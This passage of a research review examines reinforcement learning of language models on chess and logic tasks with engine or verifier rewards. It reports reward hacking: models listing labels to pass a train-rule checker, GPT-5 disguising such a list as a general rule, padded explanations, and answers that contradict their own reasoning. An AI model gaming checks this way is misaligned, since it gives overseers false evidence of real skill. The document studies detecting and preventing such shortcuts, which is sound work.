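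The booklet's ratings are even weaker evidence about the reward. Its puzzles came from several generation methods, and players with international ratings of 2200 to 2300 looked through the 50 highest-scoring positions in each theme and kept only a few. Their selection may account for much of the booklet's lead over the engine-selected puzzles. Three well-known experts, including the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, also praised the booklet, but they saw only the puzzles these players had kept.

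Two further experiments help explain why the filters worked. When the researchers kept the filters but stopped updating the model, it gradually ran out of new puzzles that qualified. With updates, it kept moving to parts of the puzzle space it had not yet used. Because a repeated puzzle earned no reward, the target changed as training went on, and the model could not rely on a single trick indefinitely. Training still became unstable after more than 5,000 steps, when reward and entropy began to swing in opposite directions, and also when the researchers made four updates from each batch instead of one.

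### Blind spots that survive more search

The puzzle generator exploited a reward built from an engine's search. Research on Go shows that an engine's evaluation of who is winning can also have large gaps, even when the engine plays far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its search budget is the number of visits it makes to positions in the tree before each move.

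In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network while planning its own moves, and its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

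It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% at one million visits and still won 72% at ten million, though these last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

These experiments did not involve a language model, and the adversary's reward came from actual game results. A model trained on KataGo's estimates would have different incentives. Playing KataGo's side, it could earn close to the maximum reward for building a ring that was about to be captured. Playing the adversary's side, it would earn almost nothing for a plan that wins. The experiments show that the evaluator has a large and repeatable error, but they do not test whether a model trained on its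 scores would find it.

The error has also been hard to remove. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of training games from ring positions. A later version, using just 32 visits per move, won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits per move with a slightly different ring.

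Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on many more of these positions, yet a new adversary beat it in 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. They also alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training is the cause, since the program meets only opponents that share its misconceptions.

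Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on but failed against a variation that a human would handle just as easily. Similarly, a rule about the board in the puzzle filters led the model to reuse the same solution on a different board. A designer who fixes an exploit should therefore expect a variant and train again to check for one.

### The point where the two rewards part

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tracked a true reward alongside the measured one throughout training on logic problems, which neither the chess study nor the Go studies did. Their checker applies the model's answer to a fixed list of examples, much as a unit test does, and does no open-ended search.

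Each problem describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer gives every listed train the right label. A model can therefore pass by listing the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars and testing the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They used this stricter check as the true reward. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one on each checker, with a maximum reward of 10.

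In the copy trained on the labels alone, the measured and true rewards rose together until about step 250. The measured reward then kept rising while the true reward levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. In the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that the weakness in the checker caused the shortcut, although it comes from one run of each kind on one type of problem.

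For the first half of the run the model was learning to write real rules, and it began to list labels only later, so an audit at step 200 would have found nothing wrong. Other results also suggest that more reinforcement learning or more reasoning effort makes shortcuts more likely. Olmo-3-32B used no shortcuts on 1,000 problems, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest setting for reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. Models that had not been trained with this kind of reward used none, but Helff and colleagues had to presume how the OpenAI models were trained.

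Gupta and Joshi report a related change in language-model evaluators. One evaluator, which had no reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. But the study compared different models and did not follow one model through reinforcement learning.

### Telling progress from overfitting in chess

To detect overfitting, a designer needs a second measure of quality that is not used in the reward, and has to apply it throughout training. Suppose the training engine gives a model's moves an average score of 0.40 at the start of training and 0.60 at the end, while a more reliable measure gives 0.38 and 0.50. The gain is 0.20 by the engine's scores but 0.12 by the more reliable measure, so about 40% of the apparent improvement came from errors in the engine's scores.

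Overfitting to the search procedure can be a problem even when the true reward does not fall. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies reward hacking when a verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. That criterion would have missed the overfitting in the train problems, where the true reward only stopped improving.

The choice of moves to recheck also matters, because the moves an engine rates highest tend to be overrated. Their scores will usually drop when rechecked, even if the model has exploited nothing. The designer should recheck a random sample of all the model's moves, and do the same for the untrained model. A gap between the original and rechecked scores that grows during training is better evidence of overfitting than a gap that was there from the start.

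**A deeper search** is the simplest second measure, because it needs only more computing time. It can expose moves whose refutation lies just past the training depth, such as the failed sacrifice. It is much weaker against errors in the engine's basic evaluation, since both searches use the same network to evaluate the positions where they stop. KataGo's errors with rings persisted at ten million visits. A deeper search also doesn't help with the pointless checks, because it would confirm that each puzzle's solution is correct and that the engine needed a long time to find it.

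**A different engine** can catch errors that belong to one program. If Stockfish takes a long time over a puzzle that Leela Chess Zero solves at once, the puzzle may be hard mainly for Stockfish. But two engines can share a weakness, particularly if they were trained similarly, and an automatic test can miss it. The adversary trained against KataGo used a ring strategy that human players later used to beat two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary itself had won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would play like KataGo. A disagreement between two engines also doesn't show which one is right.

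For puzzles, a program that imitates people might be more useful as the second program. Feng and colleagues suggest Maia, a chess network trained to predict human moves. A solution to which Maia assigns a low probability should surprise a human player, however long Stockfish takes to find it. Maia would be unreliable for checking whether the solution works, because it would make many of the same mistakes as people.

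**Human experts** can notice faults that no one has thought to measure. Players who looked through the highest-scoring puzzles complained of brute calculation, very long mates, heavy exchanges of material and pointless checks. In Go, a novice can learn to avoid the ring trap, and an expert who studied the adversary's games then beat a top-ranked KataGo program over 90% of the time. But people are slow and cannot verify a long tactical line without an engine. Experts also disagree about puzzles in which the king walks across the board, which some admire and others find tedious because they take so much calculation. People can also miss disguised exploits. GPT-5, for example, hid one of its lists of train labels inside what looked like a general rule.

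**Endgame tablebases** record whether each position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. Programs build them by working backwards from finished games, so the values are exact and don't depend on search depth or judgement of the position. A designer can have the model play endgames, count how often its moves keep a win or a draw, and compare the result with the training engine's scores for the same moves. Any difference must be an error by the engine. The engine has to run without the tablebases in this test, or its scores will already be correct in these positions.

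Tablebases can also show whether a small puzzle has only one winning move, though not whether that move is surprising. Their main limitation is that they cover positions with at most seven pieces. Most positions in a normal game have far more, so tablebases can't be used to check the crowded boards and mid-game sacrifices that engines are likely to misjudge. A model could score well in endgames and still have learned to exploit the engine everywhere else.

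Exact values also make it possible to train a control model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes such an experiment outside chess and without search. The decision rules are written as code, so a program can check both a decision and the reasons given for it. Models rewarded by an approximate measure of their explanations learned to pad them. In every replication they ended with a lower true reward than a control trained on the exact measure, and in most the difference was statistically significant. A chess version could train one model on engine scores and another on tablebase values, using the same endgames, and test both against the tablebases. The difference between them would show how much the engine's errors had hurt performance, at least in positions with few pieces.

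## What models learn from game-engine scores

An engine can score every legal move, not just find the best one, so a designer can reward a language model for a good second choice and penalize a blunder more than a slight inaccuracy. These extra scores take computing time and contain the errors described above, so they are worth having only if the model learns something from them that it would not learn from the best move alone.

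The benefit of engine scores is clearest when the model doesn't propose the best move. Suppose the best move has a winning chance of 0.95, and the four moves in a group have chances of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four moves 0, so GRPO makes no update. With the winning chances as rewards, the advantages are 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13, and training pushes the model towards the two moves that keep the game close. Such groups are probably common early in training. The positions in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* have 27 legal moves on average, and a model that picked a move at random eight times would miss the best one in 74% of groups.

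Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, avoids this problem because the model is trained on the best move even if it would not have proposed it. But a list of best moves contains no reasoning to imitate and doesn't show how bad the alternatives are.

### Training on estimated winning chances

Hwang and colleagues compared all three approaches on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They split Lichess puzzles into single decisions, which gave 19,200 positions, each with its best move. They gave the model each position in FEN, a standard one-line notation for the board, along with a list of the legal moves, and asked it to reason before choosing.

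One version of each model received a reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. A second version received a reward equal to the winning chance estimated by the network that imitates Stockfish. Both also received 0.1 for following the required format and 0.1 for writing in English. The third version learned the best moves by supervised fine-tuning, without writing any reasoning.

The test used 10,000 other puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move the model gave matched the solution. The graded reward usually did better than the pass-or-fail reward, which failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. It also did better than supervised fine-tuning. But all the models levelled off at about 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, well below the 60% to 80% that Hwang and colleagues give for human experts.

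In the two failed runs, the models chose bad moves, and the one response the paper prints from each run is close to gibberish. One possible reason is that when every move in a group is wrong, the responses' rewards differ only in the format and language bonuses, and GRPO scales that difference of 0.1 up to a full-sized update. Training also included a small bonus for unpredictable output, and little would have counteracted it. The experiments don't test this explanation.

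Hwang and colleagues tested whether better reasoning would raise the models' maximum accuracy. They fine-tuned the two larger models on about 1,000 explanations written by OpenAI's o3, then trained them with the graded reward. The models wrote more thorough analysis but levelled off at similar accuracy, and Llama did worse than before. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models lacked knowledge of chess, which reinforcement learning could not supply, and that mathematics is different because language models' training text contains so much of it.

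They tested the three models and their instruction-tuned versions for this knowledge in two ways. When asked to write out the position after one to five given moves, all six scored 0.0%. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions scored 52% to 54%, about as well as guessing, and the other three scored 13% to 43%. The models learned nothing meaningful when the prompt left out the list of legal moves.

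### Does missing knowledge explain the plateau?

These tests show that the models had little chess knowledge before training, but they don't show that this caused the plateau. The board test requires every square to be right, so a model that misplaces one piece scores the same as one that gets every square wrong. All three models scored zero on it, so it also can't explain why only Qwen2.5-7B learned from the pass-or-fail reward.

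*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* reports much higher figures with the same reward network and almost the same prompt. Without prior fine-tuning on chess, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7%, Qwen3-4B 52.6% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B 53.9%. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored zero because it never produced a correctly formatted answer.

Much of the gap may come from the scoring. These figures count single moves, while Hwang and colleagues required the whole solution. If a model finds each move 52% of the time and its successes are independent, it will solve 27% of two-move puzzles and 14% of three-move puzzles. This conversion is inexact because a model that finds the first move is probably more likely to find the next. Still, both sets of results could come from models of similar strength.

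The studies also used different models and amounts of training. Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B had already learned from the reasoning of a stronger model. The later study trained for 300 steps of 128 positions, or 38,400 positions in all, twice as many as the earlier study. The higher figures therefore don't prove that the earlier models had enough chess knowledge or that their training was at fault.

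The move notation in both studies also gave the models a clue. Standard algebraic notation (SAN) marks a check with "+" and checkmate with "#". In the position with 44 legal moves described at the start, the prompt listed the winning move as "Qg7#", so a model could find it from the symbol alone. After training with the graded reward, Qwen2.5-3B chose this move, but its reasoning described the move as risky and showed no clear preference for another. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* likewise finds that models trained only on the final move relied on such symbols.

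In the *VAM* experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed the clue by using UCI notation, which gives only the starting and finishing squares, as in "e2e4". Hwang and colleagues had also tried UCI and found that it made learning much worse. They suggest this was because the models had seen little UCI in their earlier training, but the loss of the check and mate symbols could also explain the result. Training on SAN with these symbols deleted would distinguish between the two explanations.

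Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about knowledge in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. They used Stockfish to find the best line in each puzzle, then asked Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model from Google, to explain that line as if discovering it. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 of these explanations raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 900 puzzles from near zero to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward then raised it to 48.1%. The test counted only the first move, and both the prompts and the answers used UCI notation.

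The model reached 20.1% with 8,000 explanations and 29.7% with 16,000, so Hwang and colleagues' 1,000 explanations were probably too few to show whether more knowledge would raise the plateau. The explanations may also have taught the model to read UCI and answer in the right format, so we can't attribute the whole rise from near zero to knowledge of chess.

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, one of the models in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, which allows a rough comparison:

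| Models | Chess training before reinforcement learning | Reward | Notation | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | None | Winning chance | SAN | Every move of a puzzle | About 25–30% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | Winning chance | SAN | One move | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | About 39,000 explanations | Pass or fail | UCI | First move of a puzzle | 47.6% |

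Qwen3-4B scored five points higher without the explanations than with them. The test positions were different, so the gap means little by itself, and the 39,000 explanations are unlikely to have made the model worse at chess. The SAN symbols and the graded reward are more likely reasons for the strong result without explanations.

Tang and colleagues say that earlier attempts at reinforcement learning in chess brought no meaningful improvement. That seems too strong, since two models did much better with a graded reward than with a pass-or-fail reward. Missing knowledge is still a plausible limit on how far such training can go, but the 25% to 30% figure is weak evidence for this because it depends so much on the scoring rule.

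A better experiment varies a model's chess training while keeping the reward, notation and test the same, as *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* does. Some of its models trained on 10,000 worked analyses built from Stockfish's scores before reinforcement learning, and others skipped this step. The analyses raised final accuracy from 50.7% to 53.4% for Qwen3-8B, from 52.6% to 54.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 53.9% to 54.1% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Qwen3-1.7B rose from zero to 51.4%, but its zero was due to formatting. For the three larger models, this amount of extra chess training made little difference. It may have added little knowledge, since its main purpose was to teach a fixed format for the reasoning. The paper also reports on models fine-tuned on 1 million positions to study the effect of stronger chess knowledge. Adjusting the weights of several rewards during training helped these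 models more than those fine-tuned on only 10,000.

### Rewarding top moves and ranks

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used a reward between a best-move test and a full set of scores. A response earned 0.6 if its move was among Stockfish's top three, 0.3 if the move was legal and 0.1 if the format was right. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and on about 21,000 worked examples from larger models, keeping only examples that ended in a top-three move. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO on 56,000 positions from all phases of the game.

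On 1,000 positions from games between language models, Qwen3-8B chose a top-three move 13.4% of the time before fine-tuning, slightly less often than a random player (14.8%). Fine-tuning raised this to 23.4% and reinforcement learning to 40.2%. Maia-1100, an amateur-level version of the Maia network, reached 78.3%. Liu and colleagues chose the mix of easy and hard test positions according to how often their own trained model found a top move, so the 40.2% depends partly on that choice.

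The same model solved only 10.5% of puzzles when it had to find every move, well below Hwang and colleagues' result, even though its training was longer and included supervised examples. The model was trained on ordinary positions instead of puzzles, its prompts listed moves in UCI, and the test puzzles were split evenly across seven difficulty bands, including the hardest.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top-three moves, training soon collapsed. They blame scarce rewards, which fits the two failures of the pass-or-fail reward in Hwang and colleagues' study. Adding the legality term gave the model something to learn from when none of its moves was good, but the reward still rose and fell without a clear trend. Training improved steadily only with all three terms. Tang and colleagues' pass-or-fail reward worked without extra terms, probably because their model already found the best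 move in about 40% of puzzles when reinforcement learning began.

Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding each move by its rank among all the legal moves, from nearly 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. The model then chose a top-three move only 12.7% of the time, less often than before reinforcement learning. They concluded that learning the order of all the moves may be unnecessary, or may even encourage reward hacking. But this run used 10,000 positions instead of 56,000 and had no separate legality term, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

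Ranks fared less badly in other comparisons. Hwang and colleagues found that ranks and winning chances gave similar final accuracy. (Their printed formula gives the best move 0, presumably by mistake.) Ranks helped Qwen2.5-7B learn faster at first, while winning chances worked better for Llama through most of training. In the *VAM* experiments, ranks did worse than a reward based on the expected result.

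A rank discards the size of the gap between moves. Suppose a puzzle has 30 legal moves, and a group contains the best, the second best and the two worst, with winning chances of 0.95, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. The two rewards give very different advantages:

| Move | Advantage from winning chance | Advantage from rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.66 | 1.04 |
| Second best | −0.08 | 0.96 |
| Second worst | −0.75 | −0.96 |
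| Worst | −0.83 | −1.04 |

When the reward is based on a move's rank, training encourages the second-best move almost as much as the best, even if the second-best move throws away the win. Ranks should also be more sensitive to noise when several moves are about equal, because a tiny error in the engine's estimates can move one of them several places.

How a reward counts draws also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared the chance of winning with the expected result, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. Suppose a safe move wins 30% of the time and draws 60%, while a gamble wins 35% and draws 5%. The gamble is more likely to win, but the safe move has the higher expected result, 0.60 against 0.375. Of the three rewards, the expected result gave the best learning curve on held-out puzzles.

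A graded reward can also do harm if its partial credit has little to do with the quality of a move. Tang and colleagues gave half credit to moves that had the right starting or finishing square. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points during reinforcement learning with this reward, but rose by 7.2 points with the pass-or-fail reward. Moving the right piece to the wrong square can lose the game, so half credit was often undeserved. When they reduced the partial credit to 0.2, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

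All these comparisons come from chess. Liu and colleagues cite Xiangqi-R1 as a strong result in Chinese chess from the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, but that result isn't a comparison of graded and pass-or-fail rewards.

### How the scale changes the effect of an engine's errors

Under the Lichess formula, an improvement from 0 to +2 pawns raises the chance of winning from 50.0% to 67.6%, a gain of nearly 18 percentage points. An improvement from +8 to +10 raises it from 95.0% to 97.5%, or about 2.5 percentage points.

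The conversion shrinks the engine's errors in the same way. Suppose the engine overrates a move by half a pawn:

| True score in pawns | Error in the winning chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 points |
| +2 | 3.9 points |
| +5 | 2.0 points |
| +8 | 0.8 points |
| +10 | 0.4 points |

A reward based on winning chances is most sensitive to errors in close positions. Kshirsagar's reward, exp(−loss/120), depends only on the number of centipawns lost, so an apparent loss of half a pawn lowers the reward by 0.34 whether the position is level or already won.

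The choice of scale can reverse the direction of an update. For example, four moves in the same position might leave the player at +10, +8, 0 and −3 pawns. The player's winning chances after these moves are 0.975, 0.950, 0.500 and 0.249, which GRPO turns into the first set of advantages below. The second set uses Kshirsagar's formula.

| Score after the move | Advantage from winning chance | Advantage from centipawn loss |
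|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| +8 | 0.92 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −0.55 | −0.72 |
| −3 | −1.37 | −0.72 |

When rewards are based on winning chances, training encourages both of the winning moves and discourages the losing move most. When they are based on centipawn loss, training discourages a move that wins easily and treats a level position and a losing one as equally bad. If an engine error caused the two-pawn difference between the winning moves, it would hardly matter with winning chances, but it would change the sign of an update with centipawn loss.

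The conversion no longer suppresses unimportant errors if all four moves leave the player between +8 and +10, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences again. A designer who wants to suppress these errors should therefore consider omitting the division.

Rewarding a model for its winning chances does little to encourage it to finish won games quickly. A designer who also wants fast wins might add a separate reward for them rather than return to raw centipawns.

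### Learning the game, copying the engine or using old skills better

A model's score can rise because it has learned more about chess, because it has copied the engine's preferences in familiar positions, or because it more reliably uses skills it already had. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

Engine rewards are unlikely to have taught the models chess from scratch, because there was too little training. Hwang and colleagues trained for 150 steps, each with 128 positions and eight responses per position, which produced at most 153,600 scored moves. The network that supplied the scores had learned from 15.3 billion, about 100,000 times as many. A language model starts with far more general ability and may need fewer examples, but most of its improvement probably relied on skills from its earlier training, such as reading "#" as checkmate.

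*ChessArena* tests this more directly. Liu and colleagues asked their model to identify the piece on a given square and list its legal moves, a task it had not practised. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the model chose a top-three move by 16.8 points. On the unpractised task, the share of its listed moves that were legal rose only from 51.9% to 52.6%, and the share of all legal moves that it listed rose from 45.3% to 50.1%. The model seems to have improved much more at choosing moves than at understanding the rules.

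When the prompt didn't list the legal moves, the model chose a top-three move 20.2% of the time, half as often as with the list. But the share of its moves that were legal without the list rose from 66.3% to 87.6% during reinforcement learning, which suggests that some knowledge of the rules did improve. The legality reward may have taught it to avoid common mistakes, even if it still couldn't reliably list a piece's moves.

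Gains outside chess suggest that models also learn more general skills. Liu and colleagues report that their model improved on some tests of coding, mathematics and logic, where an engine's chess knowledge would help little. The supervised examples from larger models could account for part of the improvement, since they contain reasoning as well as moves.

In mathematics, researchers often test whether an untrained model already has a skill by sampling many answers and checking whether any is right. This test can mislead in chess because there are few legal moves, so random guesses often include the best one. With 27 legal moves, a player choosing at random would find the best move at least once 26% of the time in eight attempts and 91% of the time in 64. A designer would need to compare the untrained model with random guessing, and could also train a copy on random rewards, as in the mathematics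 experiments described earlier.

Tang and colleagues' results across puzzle difficulties fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing skills more reliable. It raised accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65%, but accuracy on expert puzzles went from 26% to 22%. Each level had only 100 puzzles, so the apparent decline could easily be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written explanations matched the real solutions less faithfully on hard puzzles, which would give reinforcement learning less to build on.

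Copying an engine can fail even when its scores are accurate, because the scores assume that the player will find good moves later. A sacrifice that Stockfish scores at 95% may lose for a language model that can't find the follow-up, and a reward for that single move doesn't measure whether the model can. Liu and colleagues rewarded single moves partly because a search to depth 20 already takes later moves into account. They also lacked the computing resources to train on longer sequences of moves.

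Zhang and colleagues found a related trade-off in the *VAM* experiments. They trained models either on a fixed set of positions based on Hwang and colleagues' data or on positions from games against an engine. Training on the fixed set gave better results on puzzles, while training on the game positions led to smaller average losses per move in complete games against a weak version of Stockfish. The models' skill was therefore partly specific to the positions on which the engine had scored them. *ChessArena* does not settle how much its reward helped in complete games. Its model's rating rose from 1612 after fine-tuning to 1776 after reinforcement learning, but the second rating comes from 16 games, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

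## Rewards that check intermediate judgements

A reward based only on the chosen move doesn't depend on anything the model wrote before choosing it. The model can misdescribe the board, claim a forced mate that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward by ending on a good move. An intermediate judgement is a claim the model makes before its answer, such as "this move captures a pawn" or "this move gives Black an 87% chance of winning". If a program can find and test such claims, a designer can also reward the model for getting them right.

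The errors in such a reward depend on what the program compares each claim with. The program can check exactly whether a move captures a pawn, because the rules of chess settle it. It needs an external search to check a claimed winning chance of 87%, and the search's errors enter the reward. The program can also check whether the claims agree with the model's own conclusion. If the model gives one move an 87% chance of winning and another 60%, then plays the second, it has contradicted itself, whatever the true chances are. This check needs no engine, but a model can pass it with invented numbers.

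### Seven checks on a chess analysis

Kim, Wang and colleagues built a reward of this type for chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* and called the method verifiable process supervision. They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 analyses that a program had written from Stockfish's output. Every analysis follows the same template, going through the engine's top three moves, making the same kinds of claim about each, and naming the best one. Because each claim appears in a predictable place, a simple text pattern can extract it later, and no second language model is needed to interpret the reasoning.

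They then trained the models with GRPO for 300 steps. A program extracted the claims from each response and scored them from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Compared with | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chance | Stockfish | Full within 0.1 percentage points, then falling steadily to zero at 10 points |
| Advantage in pawns | Stockfish | Full within 0.1 pawns, then falling to zero at 3; zero if the claim puts the wrong side ahead |
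| Likely continuation | Stockfish's best line | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the next four moves, up to the first mismatch |
| Forced mate | Stockfish | Partial credit if the number of moves is nearly right |
| Capture | Rules of chess | Full if the piece and square are right |
| Check | Rules of chess | Full if right |
| Best move | The model's own winning chances | Full if the model chose the move to which it gave the highest chance |

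A claim of 87% when Stockfish gives 84% is three points off, so it earns 1 − (3 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1), or about 0.71. A missing claim earns nothing. In lopsided positions, where both figures exceed five pawns, the pawn check counts the difference as two pawns at most, so a claim of +6 when Stockfish gives +20 still earns about a third.

The total reward is the sum of a weighted average of these scores, a format reward, and the chosen move's winning chance as estimated by the network that imitates Stockfish. Kim and colleagues ran Stockfish on all the positions in advance, so the checks lengthened a training step only from about 610 to 630 seconds.

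None of the checks tests whether the claims about a move agree with each other. In the paper's sample analysis, Black is 3.2 pawns ahead with a winning chance of 87%. The Lichess formula, which the study uses, converts 3.2 pawns to a chance of about 76%. The sample is abridged, which may explain the mismatch, but a check for it would have been easy to add.

### What happened to the moves and the claims

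The main comparison covers two models with 8 billion parameters, tested on positions from 1,000 other puzzles:

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed winning chance | Continuation moves that match Stockfish's | Choice agrees with the model's own winning chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Template only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| | Then reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 18.3% | 72.1% |
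| | Then reward for the move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Template only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 34.1% | 97.8% |
| | Then reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| | Then reward for the move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 36.2% | 98.5% |

When training rewarded only the move, the models found the best move more than twice as often, but the error in their claimed winning chances rose by 46% for Qwen and 112% for Llama. Rewarding the claims as well preserved the improvement in moves and reduced the error to below its level before reinforcement learning. The accuracy of board descriptions followed the same pattern. Qwen correctly identified captures 40% of the time after learning the template, 22% after training on the move alone, and 62% after training with the checks.

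Part of the damage comes from missing claims rather than wrong ones. The test counts a missing winning chance as an error of 100 points. If Llama left out 59% of its claims and the rest were as accurate as before, the omissions would be enough to raise its average error to 73.2 points. A model that always wrote "50%" would have an error of at most 50 points.

This is clearer in Qwen3-4B. After training on the move alone, its average error was 100 points and its consistency was zero, so it had apparently stopped stating winning chances. But its continuations matched Stockfish's slightly more often (32%, up from 30%), and it considered more of the engine's top moves (41%, up from 18%). It seems to have dropped the unrewarded statement of winning chances while keeping other parts of the analysis. Kim and colleagues take the Llama result to mean that nearly 70% of the model's choices contradict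 its own analysis, but some of those analyses probably contained no winning chances for the choice to contradict.

The size of the damage also depends on when it was measured. By step 200, Qwen3-8B's error had passed 90 points, twice the figure in the table, which presumably comes from earlier in training. The smaller models passed 90 points sooner, at about step 100 with 4 billion parameters and step 80 with 1.7 billion. With the checks, both smaller models ended with errors of 24 to 25 points and were about 97% consistent.

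Even the models trained with checks on their intermediate judgements evaluated positions poorly. Their average error was 22 to 29 points, more than twice the error at which the reward falls to zero. They learned fastest on claims that the rules of chess settle. In the run that the paper examines in detail, the score for recognising checks approached 1 within 50 steps. The score for pawn advantage had reached only about 0.30 on test positions after 300 steps, and the score for continuations stayed below 0.05 in training.

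### The same experiment in school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, where the evaluator does not search. A program recomputes each calculation the model writes and checks whether the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning. They also trained models with only one of these checks, presumably in addition to the reward for a correct answer.

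| Reward | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (template only) | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Answer | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Answer and calculations | 75.3% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| Answer and match | 75.2% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| Answer, calculations and match | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

When only the answer was rewarded, 76% of answers were correct but only 62% matched the reasoning, so at least 14% of responses gave a correct answer that did not match their reasoning. This model's arithmetic did not get worse, but in a version of Qwen3-0.6B without prior training in reasoning, correct calculations fell from 66.9% to 61.8%.

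Rewarding the match alone also improved the arithmetic, from 66% to 86%. A likely reason is that a response can earn both rewards only if its reasoning reaches the right answer, which usually requires correct calculations.

The check on calculations verifies the arithmetic exactly, but it doesn't test whether a calculation was the right one to do. If a problem calls for 48 × 2 and the model writes 48 / 2 = 24, the claim passes. A model could also raise its share of correct calculations by adding trivial ones, although nothing in the results suggests that this happened.

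### Why better claims did not produce better moves

Accuracy in both chess and arithmetic was almost the same with and without the checks. The differences for the two larger chess models were 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance on a test of this size. Estimated Elo ratings rose by 36 and 74 points for these models and by 66 for the smallest Qwen model, but fell by 1 for Qwen3-4B. The checks may help the models choose better moves when they miss the best one, or the gains may be noise.

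One explanation is that the models can find good moves without making the claims. Qwen3-4B found the best move 54.6% of the time after it had stopped stating winning chances, and 54.4% of the time when training rewarded it for stating them accurately. The list of legal moves in the prompt also marks checks and mates with symbols, which help the model choose a move but don't show why it works.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without the template, rewarded only the move, and varied the limit on reasoning length. With 2,048 tokens, the model often went through the legal moves one after another without analysing them. With 1,024, it settled on responses of about 200 tokens and reached similar accuracy, so very different reasoning could accompany similarly good moves. With 512, it did not learn the task.

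With the longest limit, responses of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, and those over 1,024 tokens only 27%. Kim and colleagues interpret long responses as a sign of confusion. But hard positions may lead to longer responses, so the comparison doesn't show that writing more makes the model worse. Comparing long and short responses to the same position would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

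The claims may also be too inaccurate to help. If two moves have winning chances of 80% and 70%, estimates that are off by 22 points on average will often put them in the wrong order. The models learned to make claims about checks and captures best, but these claims are little help in telling which of several checks or captures wins. To choose better moves, the models would probably need more accurate estimates of winning chances and better continuations, which take search to get right.

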